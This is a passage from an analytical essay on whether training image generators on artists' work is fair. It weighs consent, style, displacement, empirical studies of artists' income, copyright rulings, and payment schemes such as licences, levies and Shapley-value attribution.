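Keith Haring left one of his last works, *Unfinished Painting*, incomplete to show how AIDS interrupts lives. In late 2023 a social media user posted a version completed by an AI system, and, as Taylor and colleagues recount, many people were angry at the disrespect to Haring and to others who had died of AIDS. Haring was dead and could be neither asked nor hurt, but he had made his wishes fairly clear by leaving the painting unfinished on purpose. We follow people's wills because their wishes still matter after they die, so it makes sense to say that the user wronged him. But the wrong concerned one painting and its meaning, and someone could have done the same wrong by finishing the painting by hand.

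The argument is harder to apply to dead artists. Rembrandt could not have foreseen image generators any more than Rutkowski could. Yet hardly anyone thinks that training on Rembrandt is wrong, and Goetze agrees that anyone may build on works in the public domain. Either the dead gradually lose their say over their work, or the lack of permission was never what made training wrong. The first is more plausible, since heirs can speak for an artist for a time and the artist's wishes become harder to know as the years pass. But it leaves the argument weak for an illustrator who died in 2015 without leaving instructions. An heir might agree to training that the illustrator would have hated, and if there is no heir, nobody can give consent.

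### Control over a style

Some artists also want a say over what others do in their style. This is a separate demand, because it would apply even to a picture made without scraping. Shoemaker, who compared image generators to a journal of notes from the Louvre, imagines a digital artist called David Davidson whose fans post Midjourney pictures in his style. One fan, who has commissioned a drawing of Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson, posts a Midjourney version while Davidson is still working on his. Others use the generator to make posters for political causes that Davidson strongly opposes.

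At first, some people may think Davidson supports those causes. Once such imitations are everywhere, nobody will be fooled, but Davidson will still have lost control over what pictures in that style are used to promote.

Kant's 1785 essay on the unauthorised publication of books offers some support for Davidson. Kant thought a book was its author's speech to the public, and that a publisher who printed it without permission therefore made the author speak against their will. If a style is also speech, the posters might seem to attribute to Davidson things Davidson never said.

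Shoemaker thinks they don't. To impersonate Davidson, a user has to lead people to believe that Davidson made the poster. A user can do that with a generator or a pencil, but generating the picture isn't enough. Without the deception, the poster is the user's speech. The only remaining claim is to the style itself. Davidson used to control it only because nobody else could draw that way, and if that control were a right, a human illustrator who learned to draw like Davidson would violate it too. If artists had a right against others copying their style even as a step towards something different, nearly everyone who has ever studied art would have violated it.

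The argument is sound as far as it goes, but its consequences are less absurd than Shoemaker suggests. Sobel (2024) argues in *Elements of Style* that the slogan "You can't copyright style" is at best meaningless and more likely wrong, because copyright sometimes does protect what people call style. Where it does, it also restrains human copyists, and artists have lived with that restriction.

Davidson could also make a smaller request, that companies stop living artists' names from working in prompts. A company can do this without restricting any human imitator. The complaint is that a firm uses a person's name as a control on its product, and it doesn't require anyone to own a style. According to Goetze, Stability eventually stopped its generator from imitating Rutkowski when users asked it to, but only after Rutkowski objected in public.

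### Asking first, or waiting for objections

If training requires explicit permission, the rule must be opt-in, meaning developers may use a picture only after its owner agrees. An opt-out rule lets them use it unless the owner objects. The technology writer John Gruber has called opt-out fair for public data. Mantia disagrees, arguing that making a page public lets people visit it freely but doesn't make its contents free to use.

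The two rules differ in who has to act and who loses out when an artist says nothing. Under opt-in, the developer has to find the owners and persuade them. This is a heavy burden for a collection the size of LAION's, and the developer would lose many pictures whose makers wouldn't have minded. Under opt-out, artists have to learn that a collection exists, work out which companies use it, and object to each of them, including over copies that other people have posted. One participant in the study by Taylor and colleagues worried that pictures of their art might still be on a Tumblr blog from 2013 that its owner had forgotten, and doubted that companies would honour a refusal anyway. Artists can't easily check, because companies rarely disclose their training data. A refusal that arrives after training may also come too late, because it is hard to remove one artist's influence from a finished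 model.

Opt-out is reasonable when most people would agree if asked, and when refusing is cheap and reliable. Search engines roughly meet this standard. Website owners can use a small file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the file could distinguish between searching and training, but warn that custom usually enforces it, and not law. They also suggest that platforms switch on refusal by default, which for the artist would work much like opt-in. (Spiekermann and colleagues propose a tax on heavy data use, which would charge developers without obliging them to ask anyone.)

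Some artists would worry about how models are used even if training were opt-in. A participant who sells fan art at conventions told Taylor and colleagues that consent would make generative AI "a lot more ethical", but still feared that people would use the models to make sexual pictures or pictures that demean others. An illustrator can ask what a commission is for and turn it down, but an artist who agrees to training agrees in advance to requests from strangers, and will probably never know which of the resulting pictures were influenced by their work.

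## The argument from unfair gain and lost livelihoods

In January 2026 five British creators' organisations launched a joint report on generative AI. Rachel Hill, the head of the Association of Illustrators, complained in Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* that creators were being "pushed into competition with systems built on their own intellectual property". Hill is making two complaints. One is about free-riding, or gaining from what others worked or paid to produce without sharing the cost. Developers needed artists' pictures to build their generators and mostly paid nothing for them. The other is about displacement, the work or income artists lose because buyers use AI pictures instead.

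Neither benefiting from people's work without paying them nor taking away their income is clearly wrong by itself. A café next to a theatre fills up before every performance, and its owner owes the theatre nothing. An illustrator who wins a commission takes it from somebody else who wanted it. If artists have a special grievance against AI companies, it probably comes from the companies' gain and the artists' loss together.

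### The loom and the caption writer

Suppose an engineer invents a power loom without learning anything from weavers, and within five years the weavers in the town can't make a living. They have lost as much as any illustrator could, and they may well have a claim to retraining or an income. But the engineer owes them no more than the rest of the town does. (Real inventors had presumably watched weavers at work, so their case is a little closer to Stability's.) A licensed model puts some artists in the weavers' position. If an illustrator loses a commission to Getty's generator, and none of their work was in Getty's library, they have been displaced without anything being taken from them. Photography did much the same to painters. *AI Art is Theft* quotes the poet Charles Baudelaire, who in 1859 called photography "art's most mortal enemy", yet few people now think the early photographers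 wronged anyone.

Suppose a company scrapes billions of pictures and uses them only to build a program that describes pictures to blind people. The example is realistic, since Goetze notes that developers first used models of this kind to write image descriptions. The company has taken as much from artists as Stability did and paid them as little, but no illustrator loses a commission. Artists might still object that nobody asked them. If the program made a fortune, they might want a share, though they would have to explain why their claim is better than the theatre's claim on the café.

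An image generator combines the two complaints, and the combination seems worse than either alone. If two illustrators each lose £10,000 a year, one to a generator trained on paintings long out of copyright and the other to a generator trained partly on their own drawings, the second has a further complaint, for two reasons. First, a business that undercuts its rivals has normally paid for its own materials, so its low price comes from finding a cheaper way to do the work. If it got its main material for nothing, its low price partly reflects a cost that its rivals bore. Second, a generator takes away some of the income that paid for the pictures it learned from, which gives artists less reason to go on making them, whereas the caption writer leaves artists with their customers.

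The argument fits artists as a group better than it fits most individual artists. A photographer who retired in 2015 may have thousands of pictures in the training data but no commissions to lose. An illustrator who graduated in 2025 may have contributed nothing and be unable to find a first job. A working illustrator whose drawings are in the training data still loses work mainly because of what the model learned from everybody else's. Both complaints apply most clearly to someone like Rutkowski, whose name thousands of users typed to get pictures that he might otherwise have sold.

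### What has happened to artists' work

Goetze reports that Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks Animation, predicted that AI might soon replace up to 90% of animation jobs. Researchers have measured smaller losses, and most of the good measurements concern pictures that artists post or sell online.

The most informative study, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), uses a large stock-image marketplace where businesses, bloggers and journalists pay a subscription for ready-made pictures. In December 2022 the marketplace began to let artists sell labelled AI pictures, except, for legal reasons, pictures of real brands. The study uses pictures of brands as a comparison group. It covers about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brand names such as Starbucks and Chanel, and compares how much the markets open to AI changed after the new policy with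 how much the closed ones did. This method, called difference-in-differences, can show cause because anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slump in advertising, cancels out.

Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Goldberg, gives the latest estimates:

| Change caused by admitting AI pictures | All pictures | Pictures made without AI |
|---|---|---|
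| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

The market grew a great deal while artists who worked without AI lost more than a quarter of their sales. In the 2025 version total sales had risen by only 39%, which suggests that the direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size. AI took over production almost completely in small niche markets, while artists who depicted people fared better. Goldberg and Lam suspect this is because the marketplace requires a legal release for any recognisable person, which is harder to supply for a generated face.

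The study has some limits. The marketplace charges the same price for every picture, so the study can't show whether AI pushes prices down. Goldberg and Lam did not see the sales records, and inferred sales from whether a picture had ever sold. Photographers who switched from plain coffee cups to Starbucks cups would have enlarged the comparison group and made AI's effect look larger. The marketplace changed what artists could sell but did not affect what developers could scrape. A generator trained entirely on licensed pictures might have done the same damage, so the result is evidence of displacement but not of free-riding.

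In October 2022 an American company launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at the style of Japanese comics and animation. It was much better at single pictures than at comics, whose characters have to look the same in every panel. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv, the largest website for art in this style, were AI-made, compared with 4% of comics. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, leaving out anyone who used AI. The launch reduced illustrators' uploads by 10.1%, and by 14.3% among those who linked to a page where they sold their work. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, which matters because artists on Pixiv need attention to get the subscriptions and commissions they live on.

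Uploads and bookmarks fell furthest for artists who drew the characters that AI users were posting in large numbers. This suggests that competition explains at least part of the drop, and that it wasn't only a protest by illustrators who had lost nothing. The illustrators most exposed to AI also began to draw characters from a wider range of series, as one would expect if they were spreading their risk.

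Protest or caution is harder to rule out on DeviantArt, another art website. In November 2022 it launched its own image generator and added its members' pictures to the training data by default. Lin, in *Hiding From Generative AI*, finds that digital artists who did not use AI then published 21% fewer works, compared with artists who made crafts. Because the website began competing with its members and training on their work at once, the drop may reflect both lost business and a wish to keep pictures out of the model. It may also be smaller among artists in general. Kim and colleagues found that the most prolific 1% of illustrators cut back disproportionately, and warn that studies of productive and popular artists can overstate the effect.

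None of these three studies measures what artists earn. Research on other kinds of work doesn't fill the gap either. According to Goldberg and Lam, early before-and-after studies of jobs found the largest effects in coding and writing. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) uses American national data from 2017 to 2024 to compare earnings and employment in artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Through 2023 there was little sign that earnings had fallen in the more exposed occupations, though employment grew more slowly in some versions of the analysis. This is only partly reassuring, because 2023 was early in the spread of generative AI, and Makridis measured exposure to language models such as ChatGPT, which may be a poor guide to how image generators affect illustrators.

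Surveys are more recent and report much worse effects, but they record what artists believe has happened to them. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, after checking that those who applied online were professionals. Some 54% said AI had reduced their income, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Jiang recruited most of the participants through social media and other artists, and 99% of them disliked generative AI. The researchers acknowledge that a survey advertised as about AI's effects on work tends to attract people with a grievance. In a spring 2026 survey of about 300 Japanese creators, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, only 22% said AI had cut their income in the past year. According to The Independent,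 the British report that Hill helped to launch found that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled.

The most quoted figures come from the Association of Photographers in Britain. About 600 of its 3,000 members answered its 2026 survey, and 58% of them said they had lost commissioned work to AI, the same share as in 2025. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) puts the average loss at £34,900, up 142% from about £14,400 a year earlier. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) describes this as income being "down by 142%", but income can't fall by more than 100%. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) gives a total loss of $1.4 million and an average of $48,000, so the average may be based on only about 29 photographers. It also reports that respondents'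 incomes rose by 10% over the year. They could still have lost work to AI if they would otherwise have earned even more, but photographers can rarely know whether AI is the reason a client didn't call.

Some artists are doing well. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reports on a survey of illustrators in which median earnings were rising for full-timers in the United States and Britain and shrinking for part-timers. Part of that rise could come from struggling illustrators leaving full-time work and no longer pulling the median down. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI pictures "just brought me more customers", because people turned out to care about handmade things. *The Market for Imperfection*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports similar stories from illustrators and their agents at the end of 2025.

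Artists can also gain by using the generators themselves, but on Pixiv fewer than 0.5% of established artists did so, and most of the people who gained there were probably newcomers. Artists who take up AI do not necessarily benefit from it. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a group of Chinese digital painters for five years, starting with 17 in 2021 and ending with 13. Most moved from resistance to practical acceptance, often reluctantly and because their peers had already started using AI.

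### Payment for every use

A right to payment for every profitable use of an artist's work would let copyright restrict use as a patent does, and artists would need licences to learn from one another. This is a problem for the obvious remedy if developers profit from artists' work and take their customers, which is to make developers pay for what they use. Beginners would suffer most, because they have the most to learn from other artists and little work of their own to license.

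Even a right aimed only at AI companies might not bring artists much money. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, points out that most of the copyright lawsuits over AI set technology companies against big publishers and other intermediaries, who may keep whatever they win. The essay accepts that the work behind AI deserves pay, but says copyright payments would go to people who make pictures and leave out the poorly paid workers who label them, although the models depend on both.

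Together, the two complaints suggest a narrower rule, under which a company pays only if it uses artists' work to build something that competes with them on a large scale. The caption writer would owe nothing, and neither would an art student, who competes with the artists they learned from but takes only a few commissions a year and adds new pictures for others to learn from. Liang and Lu's proposed test, which protects only works the generator could not have done without, would also leave human artists free to learn from one another. But it would do little for an ordinary illustrator whose clients have left, because a large model rarely depends on any one picture.

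Defenders of AI can also concede that artists lose but argue that buyers gain more. A charity that could not afford an illustrator can now have a poster, and someone running a role-playing game can have a portrait of every character. The 82% rise in sales at the stock-image marketplace, where prices did not change, suggests that many buyers found pictures they would not otherwise have bought. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found something similar in an experimental market for short computer games, where buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play a game that an AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one that a person had designed with an AI's help.

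Buyers quite possibly gain more than artists lose, though Goldberg and Lam don't complete the calculation. But the total doesn't settle who should bear the loss. If a new road saves drivers more than a house is worth, the council may be right to build it, and it still has to pay the family whose house is in the way, though not a roadside café that loses its customers when traffic moves to the new road. Whether artists are more like the family or the café depends on whether the company took something from them besides their customers. The free-riding complaint therefore matters even to someone who thinks AI pictures are good for the world.

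### Enough, and as good

Goetze answers that the student and the company differ in speed and scale, and again starts from Locke. Locke thought people could claim things from the common stock by working on them, but only where "there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". A farmer may fence off one field if that leaves others for the neighbours, but fencing off all of them wrongs the neighbours, however hard the farmer worked.

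Goetze admits that this condition doesn't apply directly, because a picture is still there after a developer has used it. But opportunities to earn a living may run short. Human artists study a limited number of works and produce new ones slowly, so even a very successful imitator leaves commissions for others. Because a generator draws on its whole training collection and can fill almost any number of orders, Goetze argues that it fails to leave enough by "suffocating the competition".

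This is a real difference between the student and the company, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how brains and models work. But Locke was writing about land and other things that nobody yet owned, which never included customers. Stretching his condition to cover them would also condemn the power loom, which didn't leave weavers enough work either. The argument is stronger if it includes free-riding again. Artists put pictures where other artists could learn from them, and this worked because nobody could take so much of the benefit that the rest had to stop. Unlike the loom's inventor, a company that draws on everything they shared and leaves them unable to make a living by adding to it has damaged an arrangement it profited from.

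Goetze also relies on the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that social goods, including "liberty and opportunity, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect", should be shared equally unless an unequal distribution benefits those who are worst off. Goetze argues that image generators instead take opportunities from artists who already earned little, including the workers in East Asia who do much of the drawing for animation and games, while the profits go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

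Many artists are poor. CREATe, a British copyright research centre, found that people in Britain whose main occupation is visual art typically earn £12,500 a year from self-employment, about 64% less than the median worker earns. After inflation, these earnings fell by 47.5% between 2010 and 2023. Image generators reached the public only in 2022, so they can't explain most of that fall, but they arrived when artists already earned little.

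Rawls's rule is about the main institutions of a whole society, but Goetze applies it to one part of the economy. The worst-off people in a country may not be illustrators, and some of them may benefit from cheap pictures. One profession can become less equal without making a society unjust, if taxes and public services make up for it. Goetze could fairly reply that so far nothing has made up for it. That is a good reason to help displaced artists, but it applies equally to displaced weavers, translators or call-centre workers, whether or not anyone scraped their work.

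Goetze's point about self-respect is more specific to artists, because it concerns an industry that ignores their wishes. Losing the work may damage their self-respect too. Conlon and Schwardmann chose two-thirds of their game designers at random to watch an AI design a game on its own. Afterwards these designers made games that players found more creative and more polished, but their pride in them fell by 0.14 standard deviations, a small drop that only just reaches statistical significance. The drop had nothing to do with scraping, so at least some of the harm to artists' pride may come from seeing a machine do well what they do. Conlon and Schwardmann add that national income figures would not capture such a loss, because those figures include wages and purchases but not the satisfaction people get from their work.

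Goetze concludes that royalties alone would not cure the injustice. An illustrator who gets a yearly payment for training data but no longer gets commissions has still lost the chance to make a living by drawing. This is convincing if the developer pays a fixed fee, because each further picture then costs it almost nothing and it can keep undercutting artists. A charge on every picture could reduce the undercutting if it were large enough for buyers to notice. The Marketing Science Institute's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, a summary of Goldberg and Lam's research, points out that copyright payments could, besides compensating artists, reduce crowding-out by making AI pictures more expensive to produce. Even with a per-picture charge, the illustrator who graduated in 2025 would receive no royalties, and would benefit only if some buyers went back to hiring people.

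## How artists could be paid, and what the law requires

AI companies already pay for some of the pictures they train on, though most of the money goes to large picture libraries. Whether payment becomes more common depends partly on whether courts let companies train without paying. American courts decide this under fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Neither of the two best-known American cases over image generators has reached a ruling on fair use, so the best guide is a few decisions about text.

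### The rulings so far

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other that training a language model on authors' books was fair use, but they disagreed about the harm. The authors who sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, feared a flood of competing books. Judge William Alsup said this was like objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Vince Chhabria, deciding a similar suit against Meta, thought this a bad comparison because teaching schoolchildren doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works in almost no time. He said a model can dilute the market for a book without reproducing any of it, and that training without permission will often be illegal for that reason. Meta still won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution.

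The judges' disagreement is another version of the art-student argument, and Chhabria's answer, like Goetze's, relies on speed and scale. Artists may have better evidence than the writers who sued Meta, since Goldberg and Lam measured lost sales on a stock-image marketplace. But their result describes a whole market, and an artist who sued would still have to show that one company's generator reduced sales of pictures like the artist's own.

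The authors also said they had lost the fees they could have charged for training. Both judges refused to count this loss, because authors can charge such fees only if the law already gives them the right to. Four months earlier, Judge Stephanos Bibas in Delaware had taken the opposite view in the publisher Thomson Reuters's suit against the legal research startup ROSS Intelligence. He held that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported.

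ROSS built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, taking many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld Bibas's finding that this was not fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

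Rights holders were pleased with the decision, as the title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) shows, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case. ROSS's program only returned existing text, so the fact that an image generator makes new pictures ought to help developers. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also pointed out that headnotes involve relatively little creativity. That ought to help artists, because copyright protects a painting more strongly than a dry summary. In any case, the Third Circuit's decisions don't bind the California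 courts that are hearing the image cases.

The largest payment so far came from the other half of Alsup's ruling. He held that Anthropic had acted wrongfully in downloading millions of books from pirate websites, though not in the training itself, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge approved the deal in July 2026, at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. Unclaimed money was therefore a small problem here, though the essay *ARTificial* had warned that people entitled to money from a class action might fail to pursue it. But books are easy to list and trace, and the settlement covered only those registered with the US Copyright Office, a step that few illustrators take for every drawing. The settlement also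 paid only for piracy, so a company that had bought one copy of each book would have owed nothing under Alsup's ruling.

### The cases about pictures

Sarah Andersen and other artists filed the first class action against image-generator companies in January 2023. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the artists' copyright claims are going ahead against Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, another AI company. Judge William Orrick is due to hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class and whether either side should win without a trial. There is no trial date yet. Orrick has postponed the hearing twice in one year, and wrote that he did not expect to do so again.

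Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, and Warner Bros. followed. Their complaint is easier to picture than Andersen's, because Midjourney can produce Bart Simpson and Darth Vader on request. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, a report for a Ukrainian news site, describes the company's defence that training on such characters is fair use. Midjourney has also demanded records of the studios' own use of generative AI, hoping to show that training on unlicensed work is an industry custom. The studios' lawyer called this a fishing expedition.

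In September 2026 the court approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and captions used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with a sworn statement that nothing is missing (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). Only the studios' lawyers and experts will see this data, whereas LAION's list of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion was public. Even if the studios win, the result may do little for an illustrator who has a recognisable style but no recognisable character.

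In Britain, Getty dropped its complaint about training during the trial because it could not show that Stability had trained the model there. It still argued that the finished model was an illegal copy. In November 2025 the High Court rejected that argument because the model doesn't store the pictures. It also rejected most of Getty's other claims. A year later Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

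The European Union has an opt-out rule. Under Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For work posted online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. The opt-out rule doesn't require payment, but it lets an artist sell permission, because a company that wants to use a reserved picture must make a deal with its owner. On the separate question of output, Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court thinks Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright in news articles.

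### Why a ruling doesn't settle the moral question

*ARTificial* criticizes artists and AI users alike for tending to treat "unethical" and "illegal" as synonyms. These cases show why the two should be kept separate. Meta won partly because its opponents brought too little evidence, and Getty dropped its main claim because the training took place on computers in Virginia. Neither reason shows that training is fair to artists. Losing in court wouldn't prove that a company had acted unethically, either. Fan artists who sell drawings of Darth Vader at conventions may well be infringing copyright, but hardly anyone thinks worse of them for it.

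Copyright also doesn't cover much of what artists object to. A judge asks whether someone copied protected expression and how that affected the market, and has little reason to ask whether the artist would have minded. If a legislature made training lawful, as the EU largely has for work whose owners haven't opted out, artists who felt used would still have the same reasons to feel that way.

The law still strongly affects whether artists get paid, because it determines what a company risks by refusing. If the law lets developers train on art without permission or payment, they will pay only for what scraping can't supply, such as clean captions, large files and a promise that nobody will sue. If the law requires permission, every copyright owner has some bargaining power, though not necessarily much.

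### Licences, funds and levies

Under a direct licence, an AI company pays the owner of a catalogue a negotiated price to train on it. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, names Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that have made deals with the picture library Shutterstock. Getty has been more guarded, and its June 2026 agreement lets OpenAI show Getty's pictures in ChatGPT's search results but not train on them, so Getty earns a fee without improving a possible competitor.

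The terms of such deals are mostly secret. Reuters reported in 2024 that the picture library Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies for two to four cents each. If Freepik passed on all the money, an illustrator with 500 pictures there would get $10 to $20 from each company, but Freepik doesn't have to pass on any unless its contract with the illustrator requires it. Gould observes that licensing mostly benefits businesses at the top of the market. That is because a developer won't negotiate with a million illustrators one at a time, and one illustrator's refusal hardly makes the model worse.

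Some stock-image companies have contributor funds that pay photographers and illustrators whose pictures are used as AI training data. The money comes from AI companies that buy the data or from the stock company's own generator. Shutterstock pays contributors according to how much of their work was in the collections it sold. Adobe, which trained its Firefly generator largely on its own stock library, pays a bonus that also reflects how often customers license a contributor's pictures. Reliable figures for what a typical contributor receives are hard to find. This is a weakness because contributors can't easily check whether their share is right.

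Paying artists by the number of pictures favours a photographer with 20,000 near-identical sunsets over a painter with forty canvases, and paying by past sales favours those whose work was already selling. A stock company that sells generated pictures also competes with the people it pays. On a marketplace like the one Goldberg and Lam studied, an artist who had earned $1,000 a year and lost 28% of their sales would need about $280 a year from the fund to replace the lost income.

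A collective licence could reach artists who don't license their work through a library. The developer pays one fee to a society that represents many artists, and the society divides it among them. Britain's Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), for example, could do this. Companies rarely disclose whose work they have used, so Gould's view that such licences would ensure the money reaches artists seems too hopeful. In DACS's surveys, 96% of visual artists had not given permission for training, and nearly two-thirds did not know whether developers had used their work. Without knowing whose work was used, the society has to divide the fee using a rough substitute, such as how often an artist's pictures have appeared in print, which favours established artists.

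A collecting society can normally license only its members' work. Some countries solve this with extended licences, which also cover non-members unless they object. But this means a society can sell permission to use the work of an artist who has never heard of it. Developers also have no reason to buy a British licence if they can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain.

A levy could pay artists without requiring them to make deals with AI companies. Many European countries already add a small charge to the price of copying equipment or blank storage, and pass the money to authors and artists to compensate them for private copying. A similar charge on AI companies, perhaps a percentage of their revenue, would go into a fund for artists even if no one could prove whose pictures mattered. Legislators, lobbied by every group with a claim, would have to decide who counts as an artist and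 whether the fund pays everyone equally, pays in proportion to past earnings or gives grants.

A levy doesn't depend on the training data, so it could help an illustrator who graduated in 2025 and whose work was never scraped. For the same reason, it is a poor answer to the charge of free-riding. A British fund might pay a watercolourist whose work was never used for training, but pay nothing to the Polish painter whose name many users typed into prompts. A levy on revenue also wouldn't cover models that people download and run at home, as many have done with Stable Diffusion. And a government that collects a levy will probably be asked to make training lawful in return, which would mean artists could no longer refuse to let their work be used.

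### Twenty cents a picture

Suppose AI companies paid artists $1 billion for training on 5 billion pictures, with an equal amount for each picture. The sum is hypothetical, but the number of pictures is close to the size of LAION's list. An artist would get 20 cents per picture, or $100 for 500 pictures. Getting that every year would be welcome, but it would be less than the fee for one decent commission.

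Anthropic's settlement looks generous by comparison mainly because it covered far fewer works. The same $1.5 billion spread over 5 billion pictures would come to 30 cents each. If the fund were ten times larger, our artist would get $1,000 and the companies would have to pay $10 billion.

Payment could instead be limited to professional artists' work, excluding the product photographs, logos and holiday snaps that fill so much of the web. If one picture in twenty were by a professional artist, each of those pictures would earn $4, and an artist with 500 of them would get $2,000, a significant sum for someone on a low income. But somebody would have to sort 5 billion pictures by their makers' professions, using captions that often don't mention the maker, and amateurs would reasonably ask why a company may use their work for nothing.

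### Who made the difference

An equal split pays as much for a blurred photograph of a sofa as for a painting from which the model learned how to light a dragon. Paying each source for what it adds seems fairer. Suppose a model learns from three sources. Illustrators A and B supply the same style, and C supplies something different. The style is worth 60 to the model's owner whether it comes from A, B or both. C adds another 40, for a total of 100.

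One rule is to pay each source what the model's owner would lose by removing it. Suppose a model trained on sources A, B and C is worth 100, and A and B are illustrators who work in the same style. Without C the model is worth 60, so C gets 40. Removing only A or only B leaves the value at 100, because the other supplies the same style, so neither illustrator gets anything. The owner keeps the remaining 60, even though it depends entirely on the two illustrators. Liang and Lu's proposed test for infringement has the same weakness, because each artist can claim less as more artists work in the same style.

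The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. Imagine the sources joining one at a time, credit each with whatever it adds on arrival, and take the average over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
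| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

A arrives before B in half of the orders and gets the full 60 in each of those, so the average is 30. B gets the same. C always adds 40. The payments now add up to 100, and the illustrators no longer lose everything by resembling each other. (That 100 is the whole value of the model, so in practice they would divide whatever part of it the company had to pay out.)

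The method is fair to A and B only if they deserve equal credit. If A spent ten years developing the style and B copied it last spring, they still get 30 each. A can also get more by uploading the same work under two names. Three sources then supply the style and each gets 20, so A collects 40 and B drops to 20. If a thousand illustrators work in the style, each gets 0.06. The shares also depend on what "worth" means. A might get the most if it means sales, and C if it means how varied the model's pictures are.

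The values for sources A, B and C were given, but those for a real model aren't known in advance. Calculating exact shares requires knowing the model's value with every possible combination of sources. Three sources make eight combinations, including the empty one, while twenty make more than a million. In principle, each combination requires training a new model, so researchers use shortcuts.

To find which training pictures likely influenced a generated one, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, adjust the model to forget the generated picture and see which training pictures it now handles worse. To check the result, they retrain the model without those pictures and see whether it can still produce the same image. This test is convincing, but it requires training a new model each time, and they ran it on a model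 trained on roughly a hundred thousand pictures rather than billions. The method also ranks influences, which is easier than pricing them, and a painting's rank doesn't determine what share of a fee it deserves.

Su-In Lee and colleagues at the University of Washington go further in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2025) by estimating Shapley values directly. To save time, they shrink the model and give the smaller version a little more training for each combination of contributors. In one test, they take a version of Stable Diffusion with extra training on Post-Impressionist paintings and divide the credit among the painters. But they divide only the credit for that extra training, so no share goes to the billions of pictures from which the model had already learned what trees and faces look like.

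Current methods can identify pictures that probably influenced an output, and can estimate shares among a modest number of contributors. Nobody has shown that they can estimate each artist's share in a collection of billions of pictures accurately enough to base payments on it. Better methods may come, but people would still have to decide what counts as worth and what to do about A's second account.

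Companies can also count how often users type an artist's name, a cruder measure that needs no new science. At one cent per prompt, Greg Rutkowski would have earned $930 from the 93,000 prompts that Lexica counted, and Midjourney or OpenAI would have records of many more. This would pay the artists with the plainest complaint, but not the thousands of unnamed artists whose drawings the model learned the same things from. Users could also avoid the charge by typing "moody fantasy oil painting" instead of a name.

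### What artists ask for

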